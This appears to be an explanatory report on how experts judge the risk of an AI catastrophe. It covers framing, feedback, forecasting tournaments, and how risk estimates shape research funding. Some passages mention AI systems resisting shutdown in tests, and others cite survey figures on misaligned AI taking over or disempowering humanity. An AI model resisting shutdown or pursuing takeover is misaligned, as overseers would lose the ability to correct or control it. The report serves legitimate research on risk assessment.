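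This result is very uncertain because there were only 39 pairs, divided between two versions. If about half the pairs in each version chose the gamble, chance could easily move the gap by 16 points in either direction. The effect could therefore have disappeared completely without the experiment detecting it. Both members of a pair had also read the same version, so they had no reason to notice that another wording might have changed their minds. A better test would pair people who had read different versions.

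Discussion seemed to help more with interpreting evidence. In the main survey, 65% of staff correctly interpreted a table of results when it was about a skin cream, but only 45% did when the same numbers were about the minimum wage. Staff were more likely to read the minimum-wage table correctly when its result agreed with their views on inequality. At the retreat, accuracy on the minimum-wage question rose by 12% after discussion, though some of the improvement may have come from seeing the question twice.

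A World Bank brief on the retreat also reports that discussion eliminated the sunk cost bias, the tendency to continue a project because of what one has already spent on it. The brief suggests that discussion affected framing differently because the choice between treatments has no right answer. A colleague can show someone that they have misread a table, but cannot prove that the gamble is better or worse than the certain option.

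Discussion may therefore help a panel on AI research more in checking what a safety test shows than in deciding how much risk to accept. The adversarial collaboration on AI risk is consistent with this, since most of the disagreement remained after long discussion.

Groups can also make judgements worse. Banuri and colleagues cite Reid Hastie and Cass Sunstein, who argue that discussion can make members more extreme and more confident in their views. Sunstein found that American judges voted more ideologically on panels whose members shared their politics than on mixed panels. A panel of only AI safety researchers, or only people building AI products, might have the same problem. Banuri and colleagues add that discussion could make officials more cautious if it reminds them how their organisation treats failure.

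### How closely the evidence fits AI research

No one in the studies of professionals and large stakes was asked to rank areas of research, so the table gives a rough judgement of how similar each situation is to that task.

| Difference from an ordinary laboratory subject | Direction of the effect | Strength of the evidence | Resemblance to ranking AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional knowledge or training in argument | Framing effects about as large as in other groups | Strong for life-saving problems, with large samples of aid staff and philosophers | Moderate for aid staff, who advise on spending; low for physicians and philosophers |
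| Experience with risky bets | Traders responded more than students to frequent results | Moderate; one experiment with 54 people from a trading floor, and supporting field evidence | Low; the odds were known and results came quickly |
| Experience of buying and selling goods | Weaker endowment effect | Moderate; List's field studies | Low; the choices involved no risk |
| Larger rewards for correct answers | More effort, but little or no improvement in accuracy | Strong for reasoning errors; no test of loss aversion | Low; advisers rarely earn more for being right |
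| Larger prizes | Little change in loss aversion when prizes rose tenfold | Moderate; estimates depend on the assumed reference point, and a British study found no loss aversion | Low; contestants knew the odds and played for themselves |
| Choosing for others | More risk-taking in several experiments, but less among officials making policy decisions; effect on loss aversion unclear | Weak | Moderate; funders choose for others, but AI experts share the danger |
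| More time to reflect | No reduction in framing effects | Moderate; a large sample, but a short delay and no need to give reasons | Low; panels have longer and often have to justify their decisions |
| Discussion with a colleague | Better interpretation of data, but no detectable reduction in framing effects | Weak; 39 pairs | Moderate; the economists worked for an organisation that funds projects |

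## Judging a rare event without feedback

In most experiments on framing and loss aversion, researchers tell participants the odds. Nobody knows the odds of an AI catastrophe, and because such an event would be rare, experts can correct a bad estimate only very slowly through experience.

Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 0.1%. Ten years without one would surprise neither of them, since the chance of that is 90% under the first estimate and 99% under the second. At 0.1% a year, it would take about 3,000 years to have a 95% chance of seeing a catastrophe. An expert could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten for a whole career without anyone noticing, whereas a weather forecaster who made the same error about rain would find out within weeks.

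### When to trust an expert's intuition

Kahneman spent much of his career showing how expert judgement goes wrong, while the psychologist Gary Klein studied cases where it works remarkably well. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, tried to work out where they disagreed and found that they mostly didn't. They concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust only under two conditions:

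- The environment is regular enough to provide reliable clues about what will happen.
- The expert has had long practice, with quick and clear feedback, in learning those clues.

Fire commanders usually meet both conditions. A burning building probably gives some signs before it collapses, and a commander with ten years' experience has seen many fires. Nurses in newborn intensive care can detect dangerous infections before blood tests do, even if they can't at first explain how. Stock traders don't meet the first condition, because if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

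AI catastrophes clearly fail the second condition, since nobody has had any practice at judging them. It's harder to say whether they meet the first, which requires reliable warning signs. AI systems resisting shutdown in tests may be one such sign, but nobody has seen whether a catastrophe follows.

AI researchers get quick feedback on other tasks, and an engineer can often see within days whether a change has improved a model. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for people who are skilled at some parts of their job and not others. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking unpaid invoices and much worse at noticing fraud. Success at one task can make people overconfident about another, and they can't detect this by examining their own thinking, because a mistaken intuition feels the same as a skilled one. Safety researchers also face this risk, because someone who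 is good at finding flaws in AI systems soon learns whether a flaw is real, but not whether flaws of that kind will lead to disaster.

Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein mention an early 20th-century physician who seemed good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. The physician checked these hunches by feeling patients' tongues with unwashed hands, which infected them. AI warnings could produce the opposite error, where an accurate warning looks like a false alarm because it persuaded a developer to fix a dangerous system before any harm occurred.

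These conditions apply to intuition, but a forecast can also depend on explicit arguments that other people can check. Kahneman and Klein thought long-term political forecasting was impossible, largely because the psychologist Philip Tetlock had found that experts did no better than newspaper readers. But *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, points out that the earlier study mainly covered periods of up to five years. The paper examines some forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists had beaten generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change.

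The samples were small, and the researchers had chosen events that were uncommon but not extremely rare. Forecasters could also compare each country with others that had already built a bomb or decided against it. When the researchers rescored the forecasts as if a nuclear war had happened before 2022, the specialists' advantage disappeared. So even a 25-year track record can depend on whether one unlikely event occurred.

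Researchers can check forecasts for consistency without waiting for the event. If the risk of nuclear war is 1% a year, the risk over a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63.4%. Some people add up the yearly risks and get 100%, while others average them and get 1%. The LEAP medians for rapid AI progress (1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100) imply a yearly risk of about 0.2% until 2050 and 0.1% after that. This decline makes sense if experts expect people to get better at controlling AI, but it could also mean that they didn't raise their estimates enough for the longer period. Asking them about the yearly figures would help to distinguish these explanations.

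### Reading about a danger and living without one

People can learn about a risk by reading its probability or by seeing how often it happens. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues) found that these two ways can lead to opposite choices.

One hundred students at the Technion in Israel each did three of six problems involving small sums of money. Half the students read the outcomes and probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked, with every press showing one randomly drawn outcome. When they felt ready, they chose one button to play for real money. Each group gave 25 answers per problem.

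| Choice (in points) | Took the gamble after reading the odds | Took the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of losing 32, or a certain loss of 3 | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of winning 4, or a certain win of 3 | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32, or a certain win of 3 | 48% | 20% |

The first problem is the most similar to a possible catastrophe. The gamble has the larger expected loss (3.2 points against 3), yet twice as many students took it after sampling as after reading the odds. Students who read the odds chose as if the rare event counted for more than its probability, which is the usual result in prospect theory, while those who sampled chose as if it counted for less.

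One reason is that people don't sample enough. The median student pressed the buttons 15 times per problem, or about seven times per button. Someone who presses a button seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing an outcome that occurs 10% of the time. Across all the problems, 78% of students saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied.

*Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) describes Craig Fox and Liat Hadar's argument that this sampling error explains the discrepancy. On this view, the students correctly weighed the outcomes they saw, but those outcomes were an unrepresentative sample.

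In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. Choices based on description differed from choices based on experience by an average of 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on how they measured the gap. It rose to about 20 points when one option was certain, and was much smaller when both were risky. The results suggest that sampling error explains most of the gap but not all of it, because some remained when the researchers almost eliminated that error.

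Hertwig and colleagues suggest that some disagreements between doctors and parents about vaccines could arise because parents read about the risks while doctors learn about them from experience. A parent reads that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after a particular vaccination, while a doctor has vaccinated many children and has probably never seen it happen.

Nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe, so people know about it only from descriptions, such as scenarios and expert forecasts. If the experimental results carry over to AI, people who mostly read about the danger will be more cautious than people who work with AI systems every day and see nothing terrible happen. Field's survey fits this prediction, since safety researchers were far more worried than people in industry, but this could also be because people who were already worried chose to work on safety.

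Years without a catastrophe should be only slightly reassuring. A 10% risk between 2026 and 2100 is about 0.14% a year if it is constant. Someone who thinks the annual risk is equally likely to be 0.14% or zero should, after five years without a catastrophe, lower their probability for the higher figure only from 50% to 49.8%. It should fall even less if the danger comes from future systems that are more capable than today's. Extinction poses a further problem because anyone alive to check the record will find that it hasn't happened, however high the risk was.

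This evidence can't show whether experts worry too much or too little. Hertwig and colleagues could tell whether students gave a 10% risk too much or too little weight because the researchers had set the risk themselves, but nobody knows the true figure for AI. The experiments also measured choices rather than probability estimates. An expert might believe the risk is 2% after reading about it and then act as if it were 5%.

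### When severity affects the estimate

An expert may also give a higher probability to an event because it would be so terrible. This is hard to test with real events, since the worst ones tend to be rare and get a lot of media coverage. In *Estimating the probability of negative events*, Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) avoided this problem by showing all participants the same odds and changing only what was at stake.

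Participants saw a grid of more than 2,000 coloured cells, too many to count quickly, representing the trees in an orchard. One colour marked trees with bad apples. Participants estimated the chance that a farmer's daughter would get a bad apple if she picked one at random. Some had read that the bad apples were deadly, and others that they only tasted sour. Those who had read about deadly apples gave somewhat higher estimates, although the grids were identical. The effect was small but appeared in two repeats of the experiment.

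Harris and colleagues suggest that this happens because people shift an uncertain estimate in the direction where a mistake would do less harm. If the farmer hears a number that is too low, he may let his daughter into the orchard and she could die, whereas a number that is too high leads him to take an unnecessary precaution. They don't think the result shows that fear distorts people's beliefs.

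If this explanation is right, severity should matter less when nobody can act on the estimate. Harris found no effect of severity in two experiments about a pilot who has to drop a bomb that might land on a city or on empty fields. In that story, a better estimate could not change what happened. But the stories also differed in other ways, so later experiments used the deadly apples again and varied whether the farmer could still protect his daughter. The results supported the explanation.

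An expert's answer can change substantially if underestimating a risk is more harmful than overestimating it, or the reverse. For example, an expert might think the risk of a catastrophe is equally likely to be any whole percentage from 1% to 9%. If overestimates and underestimates are equally harmful, the best single answer is 5%. If each percentage point of underestimation does four times as much harm as a point of overestimation, the best answer is 8%.

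An expert who says 8% out of caution isn't being irrational, but a funder could easily misread the number. If the funder takes 8% as the expert's best guess and then gives extra weight to the loss because it would be irreversible, the funder counts the same caution twice. Someone at an AI company may instead consider a false alarm worse than a missed danger and lower their estimate. It would help to ask experts separately how likely they think a catastrophe is and at what probability they would want someone to act.

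Paying people for accuracy doesn't fully solve this problem. *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, a 1988 paper by the statisticians Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler (reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 2012), shows that the probabilities people reveal through bets or other rewards can depend on how much they value money and on what else they stand to gain or lose from the event.

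For example, take an expert who believes there is a 5% chance of a catastrophe that most people would survive. The expert can buy or sell tickets that pay $1 if it happens. If p is the expert's probability and m is how much a dollar would be worth after the catastrophe compared with a dollar otherwise, the fair price of a ticket is:

price = p × m / (p × m + 1 − p)

If money would be equally useful with or without the catastrophe, m is 1 and the price is 5 cents, which matches the expert's belief. If the catastrophe would leave the expert poor, a dollar might be worth twice as much, and the price rises to 9.5 cents. If there would be little left to buy, a dollar might be worth a tenth as much, and the price falls to about half a cent. For human extinction, m is zero and the ticket is worthless, however likely the expert thinks extinction is.

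A bet reveals an expert's belief only if the event wouldn't otherwise affect them, which can't be true of a global catastrophe. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) avoided part of this problem with reciprocal scoring, which paid people for predicting one another's answers, so they could collect the money without waiting for a disaster. But that method doesn't stop a whole group from skewing its estimates in the same direction.

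### False alarms and missed disasters

The best-known dispute about forecasting rare disasters is between Tetlock, whose research identified the first superforecasters, and Nassim Taleb, a former trader who wrote *The Black Swan*. In 2022, Taleb and colleagues called the superforecasting programme a "masquerade". They objected to using tournaments to judge the risk of extreme events, especially those with "fat tails", where a few huge disasters cause most of the total damage. In such cases, correct forecasts of many ordinary events are of little use if the forecaster misses one of those disasters.

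Tetlock, Lu and Mellers reply in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the programme was never meant for this, but to help intelligence analysts with questions that would resolve soon. The organisers picked events they thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers also argue that the two sides are working on different parts of the same problem. Superforecasters try to tell real threats from false ones more accurately, while Taleb wants people to sound the alarm more readily, even if most alarms turn out to be false.

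Their reply gives a rough illustration of the trade-off between catching real threats and raising false alarms. A superforecaster who is reluctant to sound the alarm catches 50% of real threats and sounds it for 16% of false ones. To catch 84% of real threats, the same forecaster has to sound the alarm for 50% of false ones, and to catch 99%, for 90% of false ones. Ordinary forecasters who catch the same shares of real threats sound the alarm for 31%, 67% and 96% of false ones.

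The table applies these rates to 1,000 possible threats, of which only 10 are real. (The 1% share is an assumption for this example.)

| Readiness to sound the alarm | Real threats caught | False alarms, superforecasters | False alarms, ordinary forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 158 | 307 |
| Medium | 8.4 | 495 | 663 |
| High | 9.9 | 891 | 950 |

For the superforecasters, moving from the low to the medium setting catches 3.4 more real threats and adds 337 false alarms, which is worthwhile if missing a real threat is at least 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Moving from medium to high is worthwhile only if missing a threat is at least 264 times as bad. Someone who thinks a missed threat could end civilisation might choose the highest setting, but would then respond to about 900 alarms to catch 10 threats.

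Tetlock and colleagues argue that Taleb's approach needs probabilities too. If a frightening enough story always justified precautions, anyone could block any technology, including genetically modified crops, by inventing one. Taleb accepts that some warnings are frivolous and wants strict precaution only for a narrow class of risks that can spread through a whole system. But deciding which warnings are frivolous still requires some judgement of how likely the harm is.

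Tetlock and colleagues also concede that there are good statistical reasons to expect training and selecting forecasters to help less and less as events get rarer, and perhaps eventually not at all. Nobody knows how rare an event has to be before this happens. The figures in the table come from much more common events, so a superforecaster's advantage on AI catastrophes could be far smaller.

Each side seems right about the other's weakness. Funders can't avoid estimating probabilities when they choose which dangers to take seriously, but a good forecasting record on ordinary questions doesn't show that someone can estimate very small probabilities.

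### What the XPT's track record shows

The XPT was partly meant to test whether accurate short-range forecasters have distinctive views about long-range risks. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers, and neither superforecasters nor domain experts were clearly more accurate on those. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the most and least accurate groups differed in accuracy by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

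Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they had given to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of mathematical problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
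| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better here, but they were not better at forecasting technology in general. On climate technology, both they and the superforecasters expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. The experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts may have expected faster change than superforecasters in both fields, which would have made them more accurate only in this one.

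Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended current trends. This is partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. A rule that always predicts "no catastrophe" will do very well until there is one, so this result is no reason to use such a rule for AI risk.

Combining forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing between the groups. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Combining works best when people's errors are independent, because they partly cancel out. It can't correct an error that everyone shares, and both groups' surprise at AI progress suggests that such errors are possible.

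Accuracy on these questions was unrelated to beliefs about long-term risk, so a funder can't use the scores to decide between the experts' 12% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and the superforecasters' 2.13%. The underestimate of AI progress doesn't show that the higher number is right either, even though LEAP's experts later thought catastrophe more likely if progress is rapid. A forecaster can misjudge how quickly AI learns mathematics and still be right that it won't kill a tenth of humanity. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom will say that artificial general intelligence exists by then, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%.

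The tournament also gave participants four months to persuade one another, but neither side changed the other's views much. Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked mainly for evidence that confirmed their views, since they faced little risk of embarrassing feedback. As support, they note that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

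A more charitable explanation is that people who start with different beliefs can respond to evidence in the same way and still disagree. Suppose an argument is twice as likely to look convincing if the danger is real than if it isn't, and so doubles the odds everyone should give to a catastrophe. An expert who starts at 12% should move to about 21%, and a superforecaster who starts at 2.13% should move to about 4%. Both have updated correctly, but the gap has grown from about 10 percentage points to 17.

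A sincere belief that AI will become dangerous only once it is much more capable could also explain the difference between short-range and long-range forecasts. However, careful participants should have treated the other side's opinion as evidence, since informed people had reached it after hearing the same arguments. Very few seem to have given it much weight.

### Could a collider destroy the Earth?

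Physicists faced a similar problem in 1999, before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory. The machine would smash gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. Some people feared that the collisions could create a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that might convert all the matter it touched into matter like itself and so consume the planet.

The laboratory's director asked four physicists, Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss and Frank Wilczek, to review the danger. They argued from theory that a dangerous strangelet was extremely unlikely to exist, and that a hot collision would be a bad way to make one. They also pointed out that cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting the Moon for billions of years with similar or greater energy without destroying it.

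The Moon is an imperfect comparison because a strangelet created by a cosmic ray would be moving very fast and might break up before it did any damage, whereas one made in the collider could be almost at rest. Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Some of these collisions would produce slow strangelets, which would eventually fall into stars and make them explode. Astronomers see too few exploding stars for this to happen often. From this, the three physicists calculated that the chance of the collider destroying the Earth was less than 1 in 50 million.

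This was an upper limit, so the true risk could have been far lower, or zero. But many people found the limit reassuring, which the physicist Adrian Kent criticised in *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004). With about 6 billion people alive, a 1-in-50-million risk means up to 120 expected deaths, and few people would approve a physics experiment that they expected to kill 120 bystanders. The most cautious limit in the Brookhaven review allowed up to 60,000 expected deaths.

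Kent also compared the collider with existing rules on radiation. He argued that an equally strict standard would require the risk of destroying the Earth to be below about 1 in a quadrillion (10^−15) per year, even if future generations were given no weight. He accepted that the reviewers' main argument was theoretical and that they thought it ruled out a disaster. But he objected that people had judged the numerical limits by how small they looked, without multiplying them by the size of the possible loss.

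Kent's arithmetic is hard to fault, but probably no one could show that a risk is as low as 1 in a quadrillion. If the safety argument has a one-in-a-million chance of containing a serious mistake, and such a mistake would bring a 1% chance of disaster, that alone is a risk of 1 in 100 million, ten million times Kent's limit. For risks as small as that limit, the chance of a mistake in the argument matters more than the calculated risk.

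Even the most optimistic AI forecasts look serious under Kent's method. The XPT superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2030 was one in a million, which amounts to about 8,000 expected deaths among people alive today. That risk isn't negligible, but it may still be acceptable, because AI could also save far more lives than a particle collider could.

The physicists could set a limit because a version of their experiment had already happened many times in nature. Nothing comparable exists for AI systems more capable than people. Humans did drive other species to extinction, as the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration pointed out, but nobody designed humans or tested them first. An AI developer can collect evidence from weaker systems, but has to assume that stronger ones will behave similarly, and much of the experts' disagreement is about that assumption.

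## How judgements become research priorities

Experts who agree on how dangerous AI is can still disagree about which research to fund. Ranking risks means comparing how likely and how harmful they are, while ranking research projects means comparing how much good the next dollar or researcher would do. Research on a large risk can be a poor use of money if nobody knows how to reduce the risk or if plenty of people already work on it.

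Research may also be the wrong remedy. In the 2026 study by Saeri and colleagues, one expert doubted that technical work alone could reverse AI's concentration of power, because the organisations that build the technology are often the best placed to profit from it.

One project can also reduce several risks at once. Saeri and colleagues point out that a single AI model can help people carry out cyberattacks, produce disinformation and develop weapons, so a safeguard in the model could reduce all three risks. Suppose one risk has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and four others have a 15% chance each. A project that cuts the largest risk by a twentieth lowers it by 1 percentage point. A safeguard that cuts every risk by only a fiftieth lowers them by 1.6 points in total. The safeguard may be the better choice, even though it reduces the largest risk by less.

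### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Funders in the effective altruism movement often compare problems by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. With the following definitions, the product of the three is the good that an extra $1 million would do:

- Importance is the good done by removing 1% of the problem.
- Tractability is the percentage of the problem that 1% more spending would remove.
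- Neglectedness is the percentage by which an extra $1 million would increase spending.

In this invented example, a nuclear catastrophe is twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, and either would kill a billion people.

| | Nuclear risk | AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a catastrophe | 4% | 2% |
| Expected deaths | 40 million | 20 million |
| Importance: lives saved by removing 1% of the risk | 400,000 | 200,000 |
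| Tractability: share of the risk that 1% more spending removes | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Current spending | $1 billion | $100 million |
| Neglectedness: increase in spending from an extra $1 million | 0.1% | 1% |
| Expected lives saved by an extra $1 million | 400 | 2,000 |

The extra million saves five times as many lives if it goes to AI, even though AI is the less likely catastrophe, because the AI budget is smaller and the money increases it by a much larger proportion.

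That advantage shrinks as AI funding grows. If 1% more spending always removes the same share of the risk, the next dollar does equal good in either cause once AI spending reaches $500 million, and beyond that it should go to nuclear risk. Under the same assumption, a funder dividing $50 billion in a world with no prior spending on either cause would give about two-thirds to nuclear risk and one-third to AI. A person can therefore consistently favour AI for a small extra sum and nuclear risk for the larger share of a whole budget.

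Tractability is the weak point, because nobody has measured how much of the risk of an AI catastrophe 1% more spending would remove, whereas a funder can look up roughly what others spend. If the figure for AI were less than a fifth of the figure for nuclear risk, the extra million would do more good on nuclear risk. An area may also be neglected because earlier funders tried it and made no progress. Some fields need a minimum number of people before they produce anything, so the first million dollars may achieve less than the tenth million.

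Hadshar notes that the size of AI risk doesn't matter for funding if the risk is completely intractable, and that even a small risk may deserve more funding if current spending on it is low enough. For someone choosing a career, being well suited to a field may matter more than either consideration.

### How the tournament's forecasters divided resources

The XPT is unusual because the same people made forecasts and divided resources. The organisers asked them three allocation questions in surveys before and after the tournament. The table shows which risk received the largest share.

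| Resource to divide | Superforecasters, before | Superforecasters, after | Experts, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extra $10,000 | AI | AI | AI |
| The time of 100 new researchers | AI | AI | AI |
| $50 billion, if nobody yet spent anything on avoiding catastrophes | AI | Nuclear, with AI second | AI |

AI's share was smallest on the $50 billion question in both groups and both surveys. Participants answering the question about researchers had to assume that the 100 people were generalists who could be effective in many fields, so a shortage of nuclear physicists or virologists shouldn't have affected the answers.

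The question's $10,000 would barely change any field's budget, so a forecaster who wanted to do the most good should have given all of it to one cause. Those who split it may have been unsure which cause was best, or may just have been responding to the invitation to "divide" the money. A group's average share for AI would be 40% whether 100 people each gave it 40% or 40 people gave it everything and 60 gave it nothing.

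### Why AI came first

The experts' answers are unsurprising. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the tournament's AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, while its nuclear experts put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 8%. The superforecasters' answers are harder to explain, since they thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe but still gave AI the largest share of the extra $10,000.

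(Even for the experts, the comparison is imperfect, because different people made the two forecasts.)

Hadshar suggests that the superforecasters saw AI as underfunded at the margin. This fits their answers after the tournament, when they favoured AI for the extra $10,000 but nuclear risk for the $50 billion. It doesn't fit their answers before the tournament, when AI also got the largest share of the $50 billion. The $50 billion question assumed that nobody was spending anything on any risk, so AI couldn't have been more neglected than the other risks, and they must have had another reason for favouring it.

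Extinction risk is one candidate. The superforecasters' medians for 2100 were:

| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |

Forecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely to kill nearly everyone. They doubted that nuclear war would cause extinction partly because a war between great powers would mainly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and because some people live on remote islands or in the Arctic. They also disagreed about nuclear winter, the theory that soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests.

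Under these forecasts, AI can rank above nuclear weapons as a priority even for someone who gives no weight to future generations. If every catastrophe short of extinction kills 10% of people, AI's expected toll is 1.75% × 0.1 + 0.38%, or about 0.56% of humanity, and the nuclear toll is 3.926% × 0.1 + 0.074%, or about 0.47%. In a population of 8.2 billion, that is about 46 million expected deaths from AI and 38 million from nuclear weapons. The order reverses if catastrophes short of extinction kill more than about 14% of humanity on average. Someone who also values future generations would rank AI first by a much wider margin.

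However, this result depends on the date. For extinction by 2030, the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were ten times as likely as AI to be the cause (0.001% against 0.0001%). AI became the more likely cause only in their forecasts for 2050. Extinction risk is therefore a good reason to put AI first only when planning several decades ahead.

The wording of the questions makes it harder to tell whether neglectedness or extinction explains the superforecasters' answers. The $10,000 question was about avoiding "X-risk", short for existential risk, while the $50 billion question was about "catastrophic risk". Superforecasters may have thought about extinction in the first case and smaller disasters in the second. If so, they would have switched from AI to nuclear risk even without considering how much money each field gets. But the wording alone can't explain why AI came first on the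 $50 billion question before the tournament and second afterwards. Months of discussion may have changed some minds, and not everyone completed the later survey.

Loss aversion does little to explain the ranking. The money could only go towards avoiding disasters, so someone who counts losses double would do so for both AI and nuclear catastrophes and rank them in the same order. Loss aversion could matter if forecasters had to choose between preventing a catastrophe and speeding up a cure, but none of the three questions included that choice.

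Superforecasters may also have thought that AI risk was easier to reduce. We can't tell from their probabilities, because each one is an overall estimate that includes a guess about what governments will do. In an account of the tournament's forecasts on disease, Williams suggests asking for forecasts that assume a particular policy. A forecaster who put the risk at 2% without a policy and 1.5% with it would be estimating that the policy cuts the risk by half a percentage point.

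A fairly simple experiment could separate most of these explanations. The organisers would randomly assign forecasters to four versions of the allocation question. Two versions would be about an extra $10,000 and two about a world with no existing spending. In each pair, one version would use the word "existential" and the other "catastrophic". If neglectedness matters most, AI's share should be lower in the versions with no existing spending, whichever word is used. If extinction matters most, AI's share should be lower in the "catastrophic" versions.

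Forecasters would also need to estimate current spending on each risk and how much an extra $1 billion would reduce that risk. Researchers could then check whether each person's allocation follows from their own estimates, which group medians can't show. To test loss aversion, researchers could add a project with benefits, such as faster treatment for malaria, and describe its results to some people as lives saved and to others as deaths avoided.

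The selection of experts could also affect the result. Williams reports that the organisers recruited them partly through organisations that work on existential risk. Experts recruited this way may have known the argument that AI safety is underfunded long before they received the hypothetical $10,000.

### Comparing 24 AI risks

The XPT treated AI as a single cause, but a funder who has decided to spend money on AI still has to choose among its dangers. Saeri and colleagues compared 24 of these dangers in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings and reasons, see the others' responses, and can then revise their own. The study had three rounds and 272 experts.

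The experts judged each risk up to 2030 in two scenarios, one without new precautions and one with practical, cost-effective ones. The table lists the five most severe risks in the scenario without new precautions.

| Risk | Average severity, from 1 to 5 | Chance of a catastrophe, no new precautions | Chance with practical precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
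| Competition between developers | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The order of these five means very little. Their severity scores differ by only 0.05 points, and the chances of catastrophe are also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities and 12.0% to 21.6% for competition. A funder shouldn't prefer one to the other because of its place on the list.

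The percentages also cover very different disasters, because both a million deaths and financial losses above $100 billion counted as catastrophes. If a life is valued at $10 million, $100 billion is equivalent to 10,000 lives, a hundredth of the other threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have concentrated on one type of harm, such as financial loss, because it was easier to quantify. The 21% estimate for catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks may therefore mostly reflect the chance of very expensive cyberattacks.

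The risks also shouldn't be added together, because they can overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapons risk. If the 18 risks with at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe each had exactly a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. If they always occurred together, it would be 10%. The experts did not estimate this combined chance.

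The scenario with precautions gives some evidence of how tractable each risk is. Relative reductions partly allow for the fact that higher risks have more room to fall. The chance of a catastrophe falls by 58% for competition between developers, 44% for dangerous capabilities, 43% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 39% for concentration of power, so competition looks the most responsive to precautions even in relative terms.

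Putting research on competition first would still be premature. The organisers deliberately kept the description of the precautions short, so one expert may have imagined strict regulation and another voluntary testing. Experts may also have assumed that some precautions were already under way. A race between companies may require an enforceable agreement, in which case more laboratory research would do little to slow it.

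The study is more useful for explaining why some research is neglected. Experts thought that developers of general-purpose AI, governments and regulators had the most responsibility for reducing the risks, and that AI's users and the wider public were the most vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues argue that a developer who slows down to invest in safety bears the full competitive disadvantage, while society gets most of the benefit. If they are right, public and charitable money will add most where safer AI brings little profit. Companies already have a reason to stop a chatbot from embarrassing them, but less reason to study how several firms' products could together destabilise a market.

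### When a high risk doesn't mean more funding

Some people who think AI is very dangerous don't want more money spent on reducing the danger they fear. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential risk, mainly leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields, shared their answers to a survey. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%.

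The survey asked whether people working on existential risk should direct more or fewer resources to various problems "on the current margin". Answers ranged from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). The risk of AI systems taking over because they have the wrong goals scored −0.14, a slight lean towards fewer resources. The risk of people using AI to seize power, for instance to set up a permanent dictatorship, scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for it.

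These answers are compatible with the 25% estimate. The most dangerous problem can still be a worse use of the next dollar if it already gets most of the attention. One respondent similarly argued for giving less attention to biological terrorism, because national security agencies would probably deal with it in the near term. The respondent thought the risk of an authoritarian state deserved more attention, because those agencies were more likely to be a source of it.

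Respondents were also split by when they expected artificial general intelligence, which the survey defined as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Those who expected it by 2032 leaned towards more resources for addressing misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards fewer. A different mix of guests could easily have changed the sign of the average.

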